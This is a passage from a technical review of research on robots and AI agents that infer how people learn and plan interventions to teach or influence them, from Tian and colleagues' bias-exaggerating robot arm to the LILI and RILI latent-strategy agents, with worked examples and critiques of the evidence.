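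*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ, with reward −*x*ᵀ*Wx* − *u*ᵀ*Ru* at each step.

*W* penalises distance from the goal, and *R* penalises effort. Control engineers have long known the solution. The best command is *u*\* = −*Kx*, where

*K* = (*R* + *B*ᵀ*PB*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*PA*

and *P* solves an equation known as the Riccati equation:

*P* = *A*ᵀ*PA* − *A*ᵀ*PB*(*R* + *B*ᵀ*PB*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*PA* + *W*.

Because *Q* is now quadratic in *u*, the probability distribution of the operator's commands also simplifies to a bell curve centred on *u*\*. The internal model *θ* can stand for *A* and *B* if the person is learning how the arm moves, for *W* and *R* if their preferences are changing, or for the location of the goal.

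A one-dimensional example shows how to infer an operator's beliefs from their commands. Let *x* be the distance to a target, and suppose the operator believes that *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *bu*ₜ, with a penalty of *x*² + *u*². The equations then reduce to *b* = 1/*K* − *K*, where *K* is the fraction of the remaining distance the operator aims to command. An operator who thinks the arm responds fully (*b* = 1) aims to command 62% of that distance, while one who thinks only half of each command gets through (*b* = 0.5) aims for 78% to compensate. At a distance of 1, however, the model gives these commands standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.55, so a single command is weak evidence of which value of *b* the operator believes.

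Tian and colleagues implemented *f*_φ as a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes the sequence of states, commands and resulting states, and outputs the operator's next internal model. They could train the whole network by following the gradient because they had exact formulas for how the Riccati solution changes with *θ*.

They tested the method on simulated operators, whose beliefs they could look up. Some operators followed a gradient rule and others a threshold rule, and the transformer learned from 50 recordings in each environment. As it got better at explaining the commands, its estimates of the hidden beliefs also became more accurate. This is a success, but the simulated operators chose commands in the way the method assumes. They could not look up the beliefs of the 12 people whose data they used to fit the model for their teaching experiment.

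### Different learners, same behaviour

Suppose an arm has a bias of 1 that its operator doesn't know about, and after one trial the operator corrects for 0.3 of it. The operator might have a learning rate of 0.3 and correct for all of the bias they believe exists. Or they might have a learning rate of 0.6, and so believe the bias is 0.6, but correct for only half of that. The first trial can't show which explanation is right.

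Later trials can distinguish the two operators. The first operator's belief moves to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the correction is also 0.51. The second operator's belief moves to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, but the correction is half that, 0.42. Researchers could easily miss this difference of 0.09 if the operator's commands vary by about 0.1 from trial to trial. They can't repeat the trial because the operator is no longer new to the arm, so they have to watch for longer or combine data from several people.

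Sometimes watching for longer doesn't help. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* gives the standard model of motor learning, in which people also lose some of what they learned:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *aθ*ₜ + *α* × errorₜ + noise

Here *a* is the share retained from one trial to the next. Leaving out the noise, a forgetful operator with *a* = 0.7 and *α* = 0.3 who acts fully on their beliefs produces these corrections:

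| Operator | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, learning rate 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Half correction, learning rate 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Full correction, learning rate 0.3, keeps 70% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The last two operators' corrections match on every trial, because for both, the next correction equals 0.4 times the current correction plus 0.3. But the half-correcting operator ends up knowing the bias exactly, while the forgetful one ends up believing it is half its true size. A robot rewarded for accurate beliefs should leave the half-correcting operator alone and keep teaching the forgetful one.

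Telling them apart requires different evidence. The researchers could ask the operators what they believe, or hide the arm's movement for a trial. Without that feedback, the half-correcting operator would stay at 0.50 and the forgetful one would drop to 0.35.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that operators act optimally given their beliefs, apart from some noise. If that assumption is false, their model is *misspecified*, meaning it can't represent how the person really thinks. The transformer may still predict the person's commands well, because it can adjust the inferred beliefs to compensate.

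In the earlier example of the one-dimensional arm, the best command for an operator who correctly believes that *b* = 1 but looks only one step ahead is *b*/(1 + *b*²) of the remaining distance, which is 50%. A method that assumes far-sighted operators would infer from this that the operator believes *b* = 1/0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. The robot would then try to lower the operator's belief, which was already correct. If it lowered that belief to 0.5, the operator would command only 40% of the distance, and the robot's estimate of the belief would rise to 2.1. The robot would conclude that the operator needed more teaching, even though its teaching had made their belief less accurate.

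The numbers are invented, but Tian and colleagues warn that a transformer can compensate for a bias such as short-sightedness and so lead the robot to influence people in unintended ways. A bigger network or more recordings of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the assumed link between beliefs and actions, which can stay wrong even as predictions of actions improve.

### Average learners and individual ones

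Tian and colleagues also fitted a single rule to all 12 people, which they call an "average" model, but an average may not describe any of them. If five operators each discovered a robot arm's bias suddenly, one on each of the first five trials, their average correction would rise smoothly through 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, as if everyone were learning gradually. A robot planning for that average might give each operator a slight hint and predict a slight improvement, but a hint below an operator's threshold would do nothing.

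People seem to differ in this way, and the same person may learn differently in different tasks. Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, found that people learned suddenly when outcomes followed a rule and gradually when they had to memorise each case. Strickland and colleagues fitted their candidate models to each participant separately because averages across participants can mislead.

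Fitting a separate model to every user takes data that a new user hasn't yet provided. A compromise is to learn from many people which differences matter, then estimate those differences for each new person. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) reports that adding learned descriptions of individuals improved predictions of their choices compared with machine-learning models without them. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), a robot refines its model of a particular teammate's movements and working speed over repeated tasks. The model describes what the teammate tends to do, but not how they will change in response to the robot.

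### Models fitted to millions of choices

Tian and colleagues suggested that models pre-trained on human data could be a starting point for adapting to new people. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes one such model, Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that researchers fine-tuned on behaviour from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur matched human behaviour better than existing cognitive models did across a range of tasks, including some that weren't in its training data.

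CORE, a much smaller model than Centaur, has since predicted people's choices better. Binz and Schulz (2026) describe it in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* and built it from a few established ideas about memory. It reads a transcript of an experiment, compares each new piece with what its memory predicts, and stores the difference. How much it stores and forgets depends on context. They fitted it to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. On choices from sessions they had held back, CORE's score works out to a typical probability of 64% for what the person actually did, compared with 52% for Centaur.

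CORE also supports some of the older rules. Its predictions got worse when Binz and Schulz had it store raw inputs instead of prediction errors, and removing forgetting hurt them about three times as much. Its learning rates tended to fall as evidence built up within a game, as Bayesian models predict. Its memory also shortened when a new game began, much as a learner who detects a change should discount the past.

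CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies, but its failures are at least as relevant to an agent meant to steer people, because several of them concern learning itself. For example, it didn't show the benefit people get from practising one rule at a time, and in one condition it learned where people had not. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show how someone adapts to a car they encounter every day for months.

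A model that predicts people's choices well may still be poor at predicting the effects of an intervention. The experiments in these datasets weren't run by an agent trying to change the participants. A planner picks the action with the best predicted effect, and even when the model has good average accuracy on ordinary experiments, some actions can look best only because the model is wrong about them.

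### Doing without a model of the mind

An agent may not need to know what people believe if it can learn which of its actions lead to good outcomes. The latent-strategy methods of Xie and colleagues still model the partner, but they learn a compact description of the partner's behaviour without specifying what it means. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses no parametric model at all of how people respond.

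"Impressionable" here means that people's judgements depend on how an AI presents its advice. A doctor may defer to a diagnosis marked 95% confident but look again after seeing a warning. The system decides whether to consult the doctor, what to display, and how to combine the doctor's opinion with the AI's. It learns from records of past cases to predict the final decision and the true answer for each of these choices.

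The predictions don't have to be right in every case. They only have to give approximately the right *average loss*, for a set of comparison policies and for the policy the system will actually use. Suppose those averages are accurate to within *ε*. If the system chooses among |*A*| actions and favours low predicted losses with strength *τ*, its expected loss exceeds that of the best comparison policy by at most

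2*ε* + log|*A*|/*τ*.

With *ε* = 0.01, 20 actions and *τ* = 100, the gap is at most 0.05. The designers can also later change the cost of consulting the doctor without retraining the system.

The method needs broad records instead of assumptions about psychology. Every action must have had at least some minimum probability *γ* of being tried in each context. A hospital that has never shown doctors a misleading confidence score, for example, has no data on what would happen if it did. The number of cases that Gao and colleagues show to be sufficient grows with 1/*γ*², so it is 100 times larger if the rarest display appeared 1% of the time than if it appeared 10% of the time.

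The measured gains are modest. In the main experiment, people judged whether texts were sarcastic, and there was no penalty for consulting them. The best version of the method was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the best single policy applied to every case. On a task about art, the two performed equally well. The human responses came from a simulator fitted to real interactions, so the test still relied on a parametric model of people, although the method had no access to its parameters. Another experiment used recorded decisions by radiologists.

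More importantly for steering, the method assumes that the same display in the same context always produces the same distribution of responses, so it covers people who are influenced by the display but don't learn from it. If doctors notice that the system's confidence scores are too high and begin to discount them, the old records no longer describe how they respond, and the guarantee no longer applies.

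## Can an agent teach a person by planning with such a model?

To plan lessons, an agent needs a model of someone whose beliefs change, and a reason to care which way they change. Tian and colleagues supply both. Their planner for the robot arm keeps the operator's internal model *θ* in its state and uses the inferred learning rule to predict how *θ* will change. The reward turns the robot into a teacher:

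*r* = −‖*θ* − *θ*\*‖² − ‖*u* − *u*_H‖²

Here *θ*\* is the truth about the arm, *u*_H is the operator's command, and *u* is the command the arm carries out, an equal mix of the operator's command and the robot's. The first term reduces the robot's reward while the operator is mistaken, and the second reduces it whenever the robot changes the operator's command.

The robot can only push on the arm, not explain anything. A push that corrects the operator's belief lowers the reward once but raises it at every later step, so a planner with a long enough horizon will tend to push early and then leave the operator alone.

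### Exaggerating an error

In the earlier example, the arm has a bias of 1 and the new operator has a learning rate of 0.3, so the operator's belief moves 30% of the way to the apparent bias on each trial. The robot can't change the real bias, but it can make the bias look larger by pushing in the same direction.

| Bias shown on trials 1, 2 and 3 | Belief after each trial | Final error |
|---|---|---|
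| 1, 1, 1 (no teaching) | 0.30, 0.51, 0.657 | 0.343 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.804 | 0.196 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.60, 1.02, 1.314 | 0.314, too high |

One exaggerated trial removes over 40% of the error that would otherwise remain, but three are hardly better than none, because the operator overshoots and comes to believe the bias is about 1.31.

The cost of intervening determines how far the robot should exaggerate. Let *e* be the extra bias it shows on the first trial, at a cost of *ce*². If it counts only the squared error after that trial, it minimises (0.7 − 0.3*e*)² + *ce*², which gives

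*e* = 0.21/(0.09 + *c*).

With *c* = 0.12, *e* is 1, so the robot shows a bias of 2. If it also counts the errors after the second and third trials, the best *e* rises to about 1.32, because the same push reduces all three errors.

All of this depends on the learning rule. Without help, an operator who ignores gaps smaller than 0.5 would stall at a belief of 0.51. Showing this operator a bias of 2 on the first trial moves their belief to 0.60, but it stalls there because the remaining gap is only 0.4. The robot would have to show about 1.93 on the next trial to close that gap.

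Teaching can do harm if the robot misjudges the person's learning rate. Suppose an operator believes a bias is 0 when it is really 1. A robot that assumes a learning rate of 30% and wants to correct the belief in one trial will show a bias of 3.33. If the operator's rate is really 60%, their belief jumps to 2, which is as wrong as the 0 they started with. Two more trials without exaggeration reduce the error to 0.16, but three trials with no exaggeration at all would have reduced it to 0.064.

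### Simulated operators

Tian and colleagues first tested their teacher on their simulated gradient and threshold learners in two tasks. In the first, the operator fires a spacecraft's engines to keep it upright as it lands and has to learn how strongly the spacecraft responds. In the second, the operator guides a robot arm to a series of goals and has to learn how responsive the arm is and how far a faulty motor makes it lag in one direction.

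Exact planning was impractical, so they trained the robot by reinforcement learning on interactions generated by the fitted model. They compared it with a robot that had the operators' true learning rule, one that never intervened and one that disturbed the commands at random. The robot trained on the fitted model did about as well as the one with the true rule, and corrected the operators' beliefs significantly faster than the other two.

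In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped intervening once the operator's internal model was accurate enough. The exception was the threshold learner with the robot arm. This operator ignored small discrepancies, so the robot had to keep intervening.

However, the simulated operators learn from the command that the arm carries out, shifting their beliefs so that it seems more like the best command. When the robot doesn't intervene, that command is their own, so under the published rule an unaided operator has little to learn from. Real operators can also watch where the arm goes, so the simulations may overstate the benefit of teaching.

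### Ten people and a robot arm

The test with people used a real robot arm with seven joints. Participants moved its hand parallel to a tabletop by pointing with an index finger in front of a webcam, visiting four goals in a diamond pattern. Software gave the arm a bias in one of two directions.

The robot planned with the average rule fitted to 12 people, who had learned to operate the arm without help. Ten other people took part in the test. Each used the arm with and without teaching, with a different bias in each condition, and completed three runs of about a minute per condition. The order of the conditions varied between participants, and they practised with the normal arm in between to reset their expectations.

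The robot's early exaggeration pushed the arm further off course than the bias alone would have. Afterward, participants followed the intended path more closely than they did at the same stage without teaching. Their commands were also significantly closer to the best ones for the arm's true physics (*F*(1, 19) = 12.9, *p* = 0.001).

Participants didn't notice the improvement. Their ratings of their own performance (*p* = 0.689) and of how well they understood the arm (*p* = 0.299) didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to see a difference.

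This is evidence that a robot can improve how people act by planning with a fitted model of learning, but it comes from ten people with technical backgrounds. It is weaker evidence about what they learned. Tian and colleagues measured people's commands, which are only a proxy for their beliefs, while the robot still controlled half of each motion. A final run with the person in full control would have been a better test. The benefit of teaching also didn't clearly differ between the first and second halves of the interaction (*p* = 0.098), although lasting lessons should help more in the second half.

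*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people also change how they perform a task when demonstrating it to a learner, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching predicts.

### Checking what the learner knows

Tian and colleagues' planner treats its estimate of the operator's beliefs as if it were correct. A human teacher who was unsure would ask a question. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) includes asking questions as an option in the planning problem. The hidden state is what the student knows, and the student's answers are evidence about it.

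In one task, the letters A to F stand for the numbers 0 to 5 in an unknown order, which allows 720 possible codes. The teacher can show an example, such as B + F = 5 (about 7 seconds), ask a quiz question without revealing the answer (6.6 seconds), or ask a question and then give feedback (12 seconds). An example may change what the student believes, while a quiz question only shows the teacher what the student already believes.

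For each action, the planner predicts how the student might respond and how each response would change its estimate. It plans two actions ahead and adds up the time they take. It then adds a penalty, which is the probability that the student still has the wrong code times ten times the duration of the shortest action. The shortest action takes 6.6 seconds, so if the student has a 60% chance of being wrong, the penalty is 0.6 × 10 × 6.6, or about 40 seconds.

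Rafferty and colleagues ran simulations and experiments with people on two tasks, and report that this kind of planning can speed up learning compared with baseline teaching. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, repeated only the simulations. They paired six teachers with three kinds of simulated student, 50 times each. The table gives the share of students who hadn't learned the letter code after 120 teaching actions.

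| Teacher | Student with no memory of past examples | Student who remembers two past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 50% | 0% |
| Most informative next example | 32% | 0% |
| Planner that assumes no memory | 22% | 0% |
| Planner that assumes memory of two actions | 18% | 0% |
| Planner that assumes the student weighs every possible code | 96% | 26% |

The last planner did worse than random teaching because it overestimated its students, assuming they would rule out every code that conflicted with an example. After 12 actions it set only quiz questions, which were the quickest option but gave the students no new information. It also did not detect when its estimate of a student had gone wrong.

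The second teacher in the table uses a model of how students learn, but it looks only one step ahead and never asks questions. In a second task, students had to guess a rule for a set of numbers. The planners did far better than this teacher in the original simulations of that task, but had no clear advantage in the replication. The replication therefore gives more reason to doubt the value of looking several steps ahead than the value of modeling how students learn.

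### Teaching a skill without predicting each lesson's effect

A student working on a letter code can hold only 720 possible beliefs, but a student learning to drive can make far more kinds of steering errors. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues describe motor teaching as a POMDP in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (2022). The state is how the student currently performs the task, the teacher's actions are practice exercises, and the reward is how much the gap between student and expert shrinks. They don't solve the POMDP because they know of no usable model of how an exercise changes a student's movements.

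Their method compares the student with an expert instead. An algorithm cuts recordings of expert performances into short stretches and groups similar ones as skills. It then looks for the same skills in the student's attempts. If an expert skill is missing, the student's estimated ability at that skill falls by the size of their penalty score divided by the skill's position in the expert's sequence. For example, a student with a score of −12 who misses the first and third skills loses 12 points on the first and 4 on the third. The system builds drills around the weakest skills, combining each with the movements that usually go with it.

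Srivastava and colleagues tested this online with people who parked a simulated car using a joystick (n = 20) or wrote Balinese characters using a mouse or trackpad (n = 25). Students who practised separate skills improved significantly more (by around 40%) than students who practised whole performances. Drills chosen at random were no better than separate skills. Drills chosen for the individual student produced up to 25% more improvement than separate skills, but the evidence was marginal (*p* ≈ 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking).

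In the writing task, students rated the individualized drills as more helpful than the alternatives. In the parking task, they rated practice on separate skills as significantly more helpful, even though students given individualized drills improved more on average. Many of the parking drills involved reversing, a common weakness. In final-test situations where the expert would have reversed into a space, 53% of the students who had done these drills tried to do so, compared with 27% of the others. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the drills may have been frustrating because they taught something hard. If so, a system that chose exercises by students' ratings would have dropped the more useful ones.

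### Helping now or teaching for later

Exaggerating an arm's bias makes the arm harder to use for a while. In the earlier example, suppose the operator corrects for the full bias they believe the arm has. Without teaching, the arm misses by 1, 0.7 and 0.49 on the first three trials. If the robot exaggerates the bias to 2 on the first trial, the misses are 2, 0.4 and 0.28.

Over many trials, the misses in both sequences add up to 3.33. Each miss moves the operator's belief by 30% of the miss's size, and the belief has to move by 1 in total, so the misses must add up to 1/0.3. For this kind of learner, exaggeration that doesn't overshoot can only move the misses earlier. That is worthwhile if early mistakes do little harm, perhaps because the operator is practising over an empty table. Exaggeration is more worthwhile for the operator who ignores small gaps, since without help they would go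 on missing by 0.49 indefinitely. Tian and colleagues' teaching reward has no term for how well the arm performs the task, so their planner incurred no penalty for early misses.

Ordinary assistance has the opposite problem. If the robot cancels the bias, the arm goes where the operator points, so the operator can't discover the bias. When the help stops, the arm misses by 1, as it would have on the first trial. Srivastava and colleagues warn that such assistance can become a crutch.

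Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, put both aims into one reward:

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help, and *λ* sets how much learning counts. Suppose a recommendation leads to 80% correct answers now and 60% later, while an explanation without a recommendation leads to 70% now and 66% later. The explanation is the better choice only if *λ* is above 0.625. But if the person will face two or more similar decisions alone, the explanation produces more correct answers in total, because on average it loses 0.1 correct answers now and gains 0.06 on each later decision.

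Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For each question, the system could show an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, offer the recommendation and explanation on request, or show nothing. To collect training data, Buçinca and colleagues gave 142 people different kinds of help, largely at random, and tested them without help before, between and after the assisted questions. They then used reinforcement learning to estimate which kind of help worked best in each of 64 situations, defined partly by the person's past answers and their *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The method estimates the value of each kind of help from the test answers that came after it, without an explicit rule for how people learn.

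Buçinca and colleagues then tested the resulting policies in experiments with 316 and 964 people. Accuracy was the easier target. In both experiments, the policy trained for accuracy produced more correct answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% right with this policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. However, the policy had an unrealistic advantage because one of its inputs was whether the AI's answer was correct, so it could withhold help when the AI was wrong.

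The results for learning were much weaker. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the policy trained for learning than with the one trained for accuracy (*p* = 0.02), but people with a high need for cognition didn't. Neither group learned significantly more than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second, larger experiment, the overall differences in learning between policies weren't significant for either group. Buçinca and colleagues point out that few kinds of AI help are known to teach people anything, and that the second experiment had 15 practice questions, compared with 21 in the first. The whole session typically took about 14 minutes, so the test of learning came only minutes after the practice.

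A policy that weighted both aims equally did not differ significantly from the accuracy policy on accuracy, or from the learning policy on learning. This is only weak evidence that one system can do both, because the learning policy hadn't produced a reliable gain for the combined policy to match.

Buçinca and colleagues found a clearer sign of conflict when they compared two fixed kinds of help. People with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations (*p* = 0.04), but with explanations alone they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.04). In this study, an AI that was wrong still gave a true explanation, but one that pointed towards the worse choice, so people could learn something true about exercise while getting the question wrong.

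### AI tutors in schools

Much larger trials have tested AI tutors, but not this kind of planning. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Classes that used the tutor for about half their lessons over eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, and students who started out stronger benefited more. The tutor mostly asked guiding questions, and teachers designed the lessons around it. The trial tested the tutor and these lessons together, and *Teaching with Gemini* describes no planner that predicts how each student's knowledge will change.

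In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those assigned to the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from the site without AI. One explanation the paper offers is that students seldom used the tutor. Chalkbeat describes Khanmigo as programmed to respond to questions without giving away answers, a fixed coaching rule that doesn't require a model of how the student learns. So neither the gain in Sierra Leone nor the small effect in Tennessee is evidence about whether planning with learner models works.

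## How can an agent change a partner's strategy without modelling their beliefs?

Xie and colleagues built an air-hockey robot that learned from play how the striker's next shot depends on the blocker's last move. Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), summarises the partner's way of playing in eight numbers, the latent strategy *z*. Unlike Tian and colleagues' teaching robot, which needed a rule for how its operator's beliefs change, the air-hockey robot had no description of beliefs.

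### Predicting the next round from the last one

Let *τ*ⁱ be everything the agent records in round *i*: its own states, actions and rewards at each time step. If *z*ⁱ is the partner's strategy in that round, the latent dynamics *f* produce the next one:

*z*ⁱ⁺¹ ~ *f*(· | *z*ⁱ, *τ*ⁱ)

The agent sees neither *z* nor *f*, so it trains two neural networks. The *encoder* takes the record of one round and guesses the partner's strategy in the next round. It doesn't need *z*ⁱ as a separate input, because the record often shows which strategy the partner was using. The *decoder* takes this guess and a state and action from the next round, and predicts the reward and the state that followed.

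There are no correct answers to train the encoder on, since nobody observes the strategies. LILI uses the decoder's errors instead. The computer takes two consecutive rounds from memory, encodes the earlier one, and adjusts both networks to make the later one as probable as possible:

max Σ log *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *τ*ⁱ⁻¹), summed over the time steps of round *i* and over rounds.

In round 8, the positions that earn the blocker a reward depend on where the striker shoots. The decoder can therefore predict that round's rewards only if the eight numbers computed from round 7 carry information about where the shot will go. This is how the encoder learns about the striker's aim from the agent's own rewards.

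### Why influence appears without a reward for it

The policy, another network, chooses actions from the current state and the predicted *z*. The agent trains it by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over all rounds:

E[ Σᵢ *γ*ⁱ Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *z*ⁱ) ]

Here *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rounds count for less. The formula includes no reward for changing the partner's strategy. But the partner's next strategy depends on what the agent does now, so if some of the partner's strategies give the agent more reward than others, the best policy will lead the partner to adopt them.

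For example, the hockey striker was a robot that followed a lookup table. After a shot down the middle, it aimed left if the puck had arrived to the left of the blocker's final position, and right if it had arrived to the right. The blocker could save a middle shot with either half of its paddle, and that choice determined the next shot. A save was worth 1, or 2 on the left, ignoring a small penalty for distance from the puck. An agent that counts only the current round therefore gets 1 for saving a middle shot with either half. An agent that also counts the next round gets 1 + 2*γ* if it draws the next shot to the left and saves it, and 1 + *γ* if it draws the shot to the right and saves it.

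By continuing like this, the blocker can make every second shot go left. If it blocked every shot, its average reward would be 1.5 per round, compared with 1.33 if the shots were spread evenly. This is probably also why LILI learned to block with the edges of its paddle, the habit that kept it out of the match against a human.

Looking ahead did not help LILI when the agent could do equally well with every partner strategy. In three such simulations, the full method performed the same as the version that considers only the current round's reward. In one, a spacecraft had to land on a hidden pad that alternated between two positions whatever the agent did. In the other two, the agent had to overtake a car that moved into whichever lane the agent had last used to pass.

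Prediction still mattered a lot. Xie and colleagues compared LILI with an agent that didn't model a latent strategy (SAC), one that treated the partner as part of a general hidden state (SLAC), and one that modelled a changing strategy but assumed its own actions didn't affect the change (LILAC). In the simpler driving simulation, SAC and LILAC succeeded in roughly half their attempts, about as often as an agent choosing lanes at random. SLAC kept trying the same lane and failing. In the game where a hidden target moves around a circle, LILAC did best of the three, but it just went to the centre, which is a safe choice for an agent that can't tell where the target is.

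All the training partners were scripted, and most needed a memory of only one round. Xie and colleagues also tried targets that moved according to where the agent had finished in most of the last *N* rounds, and gave the encoder all *N* rounds as input. The table shows average reward, where closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Told where the target is | −0.56 |
| LILI, *N* = 1 | −0.72 |
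| LILI, *N* = 3 | −0.90 |
| LILI, *N* = 5 | −1.74 |
| LILI, *N* = 7 | −3.23 |
| LILI, *N* = 11 | −4.49 |
| No latent strategy | −5.16 |

Random variation in the target's movements reduced LILI's performance less. LILI scored −1.72 even when the standard deviation of that variation equalled the average step. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short histories, so they regard small values of *N* as realistic. This expectation may be optimistic, because Eckstein and colleagues predicted human choices much better after adding a richer memory to their model.

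### Partners who follow different rules

LILI learns one rule of adaptation and applies it to everybody. Suppose a robot picks a green block and the person next picks an orange one. The person may be avoiding the robot's colour, or they may pick orange every time. One round isn't enough to tell which, but a few more could be.

*RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gives the robot's encoder the last four rounds as input. The robot trains with scripted partners who follow different rules, and after each round there is a 1% chance that the partner changes without notice. For a new partner, a version called RILI-Transfer freezes the policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It takes 10 to 80 varied movements from its training, uses the decoder to predict the reward each would earn with this partner, and carries out the one with the highest predicted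 reward.

Parekh and colleagues tested it on 18 people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower. The robot had a target tower that the participants were not told about, and it could only vary how far it pushed each block. Because the researchers expected everyone to put the nearest block at the bottom, they assigned building rules: six people built from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot had trained with scripts for the first two rules but not the last.

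Within 35 towers, RILI-Transfer learned to space out the blocks so that people in all three groups tended to build the target tower. The comparison robot used a variant of LILI that encourages partners to keep a stable strategy. It often left the blocks at similar distances, and people then stacked them in no particular order.

Unlike the hockey experiment, this is evidence of influence on real people. But the participants had been told how to respond to the robot. The robot learned each person's rule and used it to get its target tower, but didn't change the rule. RILI-Transfer also picks each movement for its predicted reward in the current round, so the study provides little evidence about steering across rounds.

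#### Separating the strategy from the rule

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, gave RILI a separate description of the partner's rule, *p*:

*p* = *E*ₚ(*z*ⁱ, *z*ⁱ⁻¹, *z*ⁱ⁻², *z*ⁱ⁻³)

*z*ⁱ⁺¹ = *φ*(*p*, *z*ⁱ, *τ*ⁱ)

The strategy *z* describes what the partner is doing now, and *p* describes how their strategy tends to change. The network *E*ₚ infers *p* from the last four strategies, and the network *φ* uses *p* to predict the next strategy. Both networks also output a standard deviation, which the policy uses to choose safer actions when the prediction is uncertain.

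In simulation, the robot trained with about 300 partners in turn and could still coordinate with the first five afterwards. Parekh and Losey then asked people online how they would evade the robot, and used the answers to script four new partners. RILI did worse with these partners at first but recovered over 1,000 rounds, far more practice than most people would tolerate.

They also derived a bound on how well the robot will do with partners it hasn't met. With costs scaled from 0 to 1, and after training with *N* partners, the average cost for new partners exceeds the average cost in training by at most

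√[ (KL + log(2√*N*/*δ*)) / 2*N* ]

with probability 1 − *δ*. KL measures how far the learned distributions of *z* and *p* have moved from a standard bell curve. Even if KL were 0 and *δ* were 0.05, this margin would be 0.49 after 10 partners and 0.26 after 40, and it would take about 330 to bring it down to 0.10. The bound also holds only if new partners come from the same population as the training partners, which a handful of scripts can't guarantee for human users.

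#### A game of tag

In Parekh and Losey's first user study, 22 people played tag against LILI and RILI agents that started with no training. Each round, the person chose a hiding place on a circle and the agent tried to reach it without seeing it. In early trials everyone had moved to the point opposite the agent, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle. Within that limit, people could evade as they liked. Each agent played 15,000 rounds in total and kept what it had learned from one person to the next.

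RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. A comparison of 22 people could not produce a test statistic this large (*Z* = −12.8), so the test must have counted smaller units, such as rounds, as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The agent always started in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when people hid there. Someone who ignored the agent would hide there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (*p* < 0.001). This result comes closer than the tower experiment to showing that a latent-strategy agent can steer how people adapt, because the players chose their own rules and the effect carried over from one round to the next. However, if everyone played equally often, each person played about 680 rounds per method, so the last 1,000 rounds came from only two people.

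In the second user study, a robot tried to pick the same block as a person from a row of five. The robot had trained with scripted partners that copied, avoided or ignored it. Eleven people each played 30 rounds with each method, and the researchers asked them to choose a pattern and stick to it. RILI matched the person's choices more often than LILI for 10 of the 11. LILI picked the middle block 86.7% of the time, although people playing with it chose that block only 33.6% of the time.

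This is good evidence of prediction, but not of steering. The robot received a bonus when people picked the block on their far right. With RILI, people chose one of the two end blocks 41% of the time, close to the 40% expected if they chose at random. That figure combines the left and right ends, so a shift towards the right is possible, but there is no sign of one.

### Combining fragments of human play

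Training on people from scratch took thousands of rounds, and training on scripts limits the robot to behaviour that a programmer thought of. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) avoids both problems by training an agent on recordings of people playing with each other. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and tries nothing out until training is over.

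Hong and colleagues wanted the agent to discover ways of influencing its partner that nobody in the recordings had used. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen, put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it.

Offline reinforcement learning can do this because it estimates the value of each action from the value of the situation it leads to:

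*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + *γ* max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

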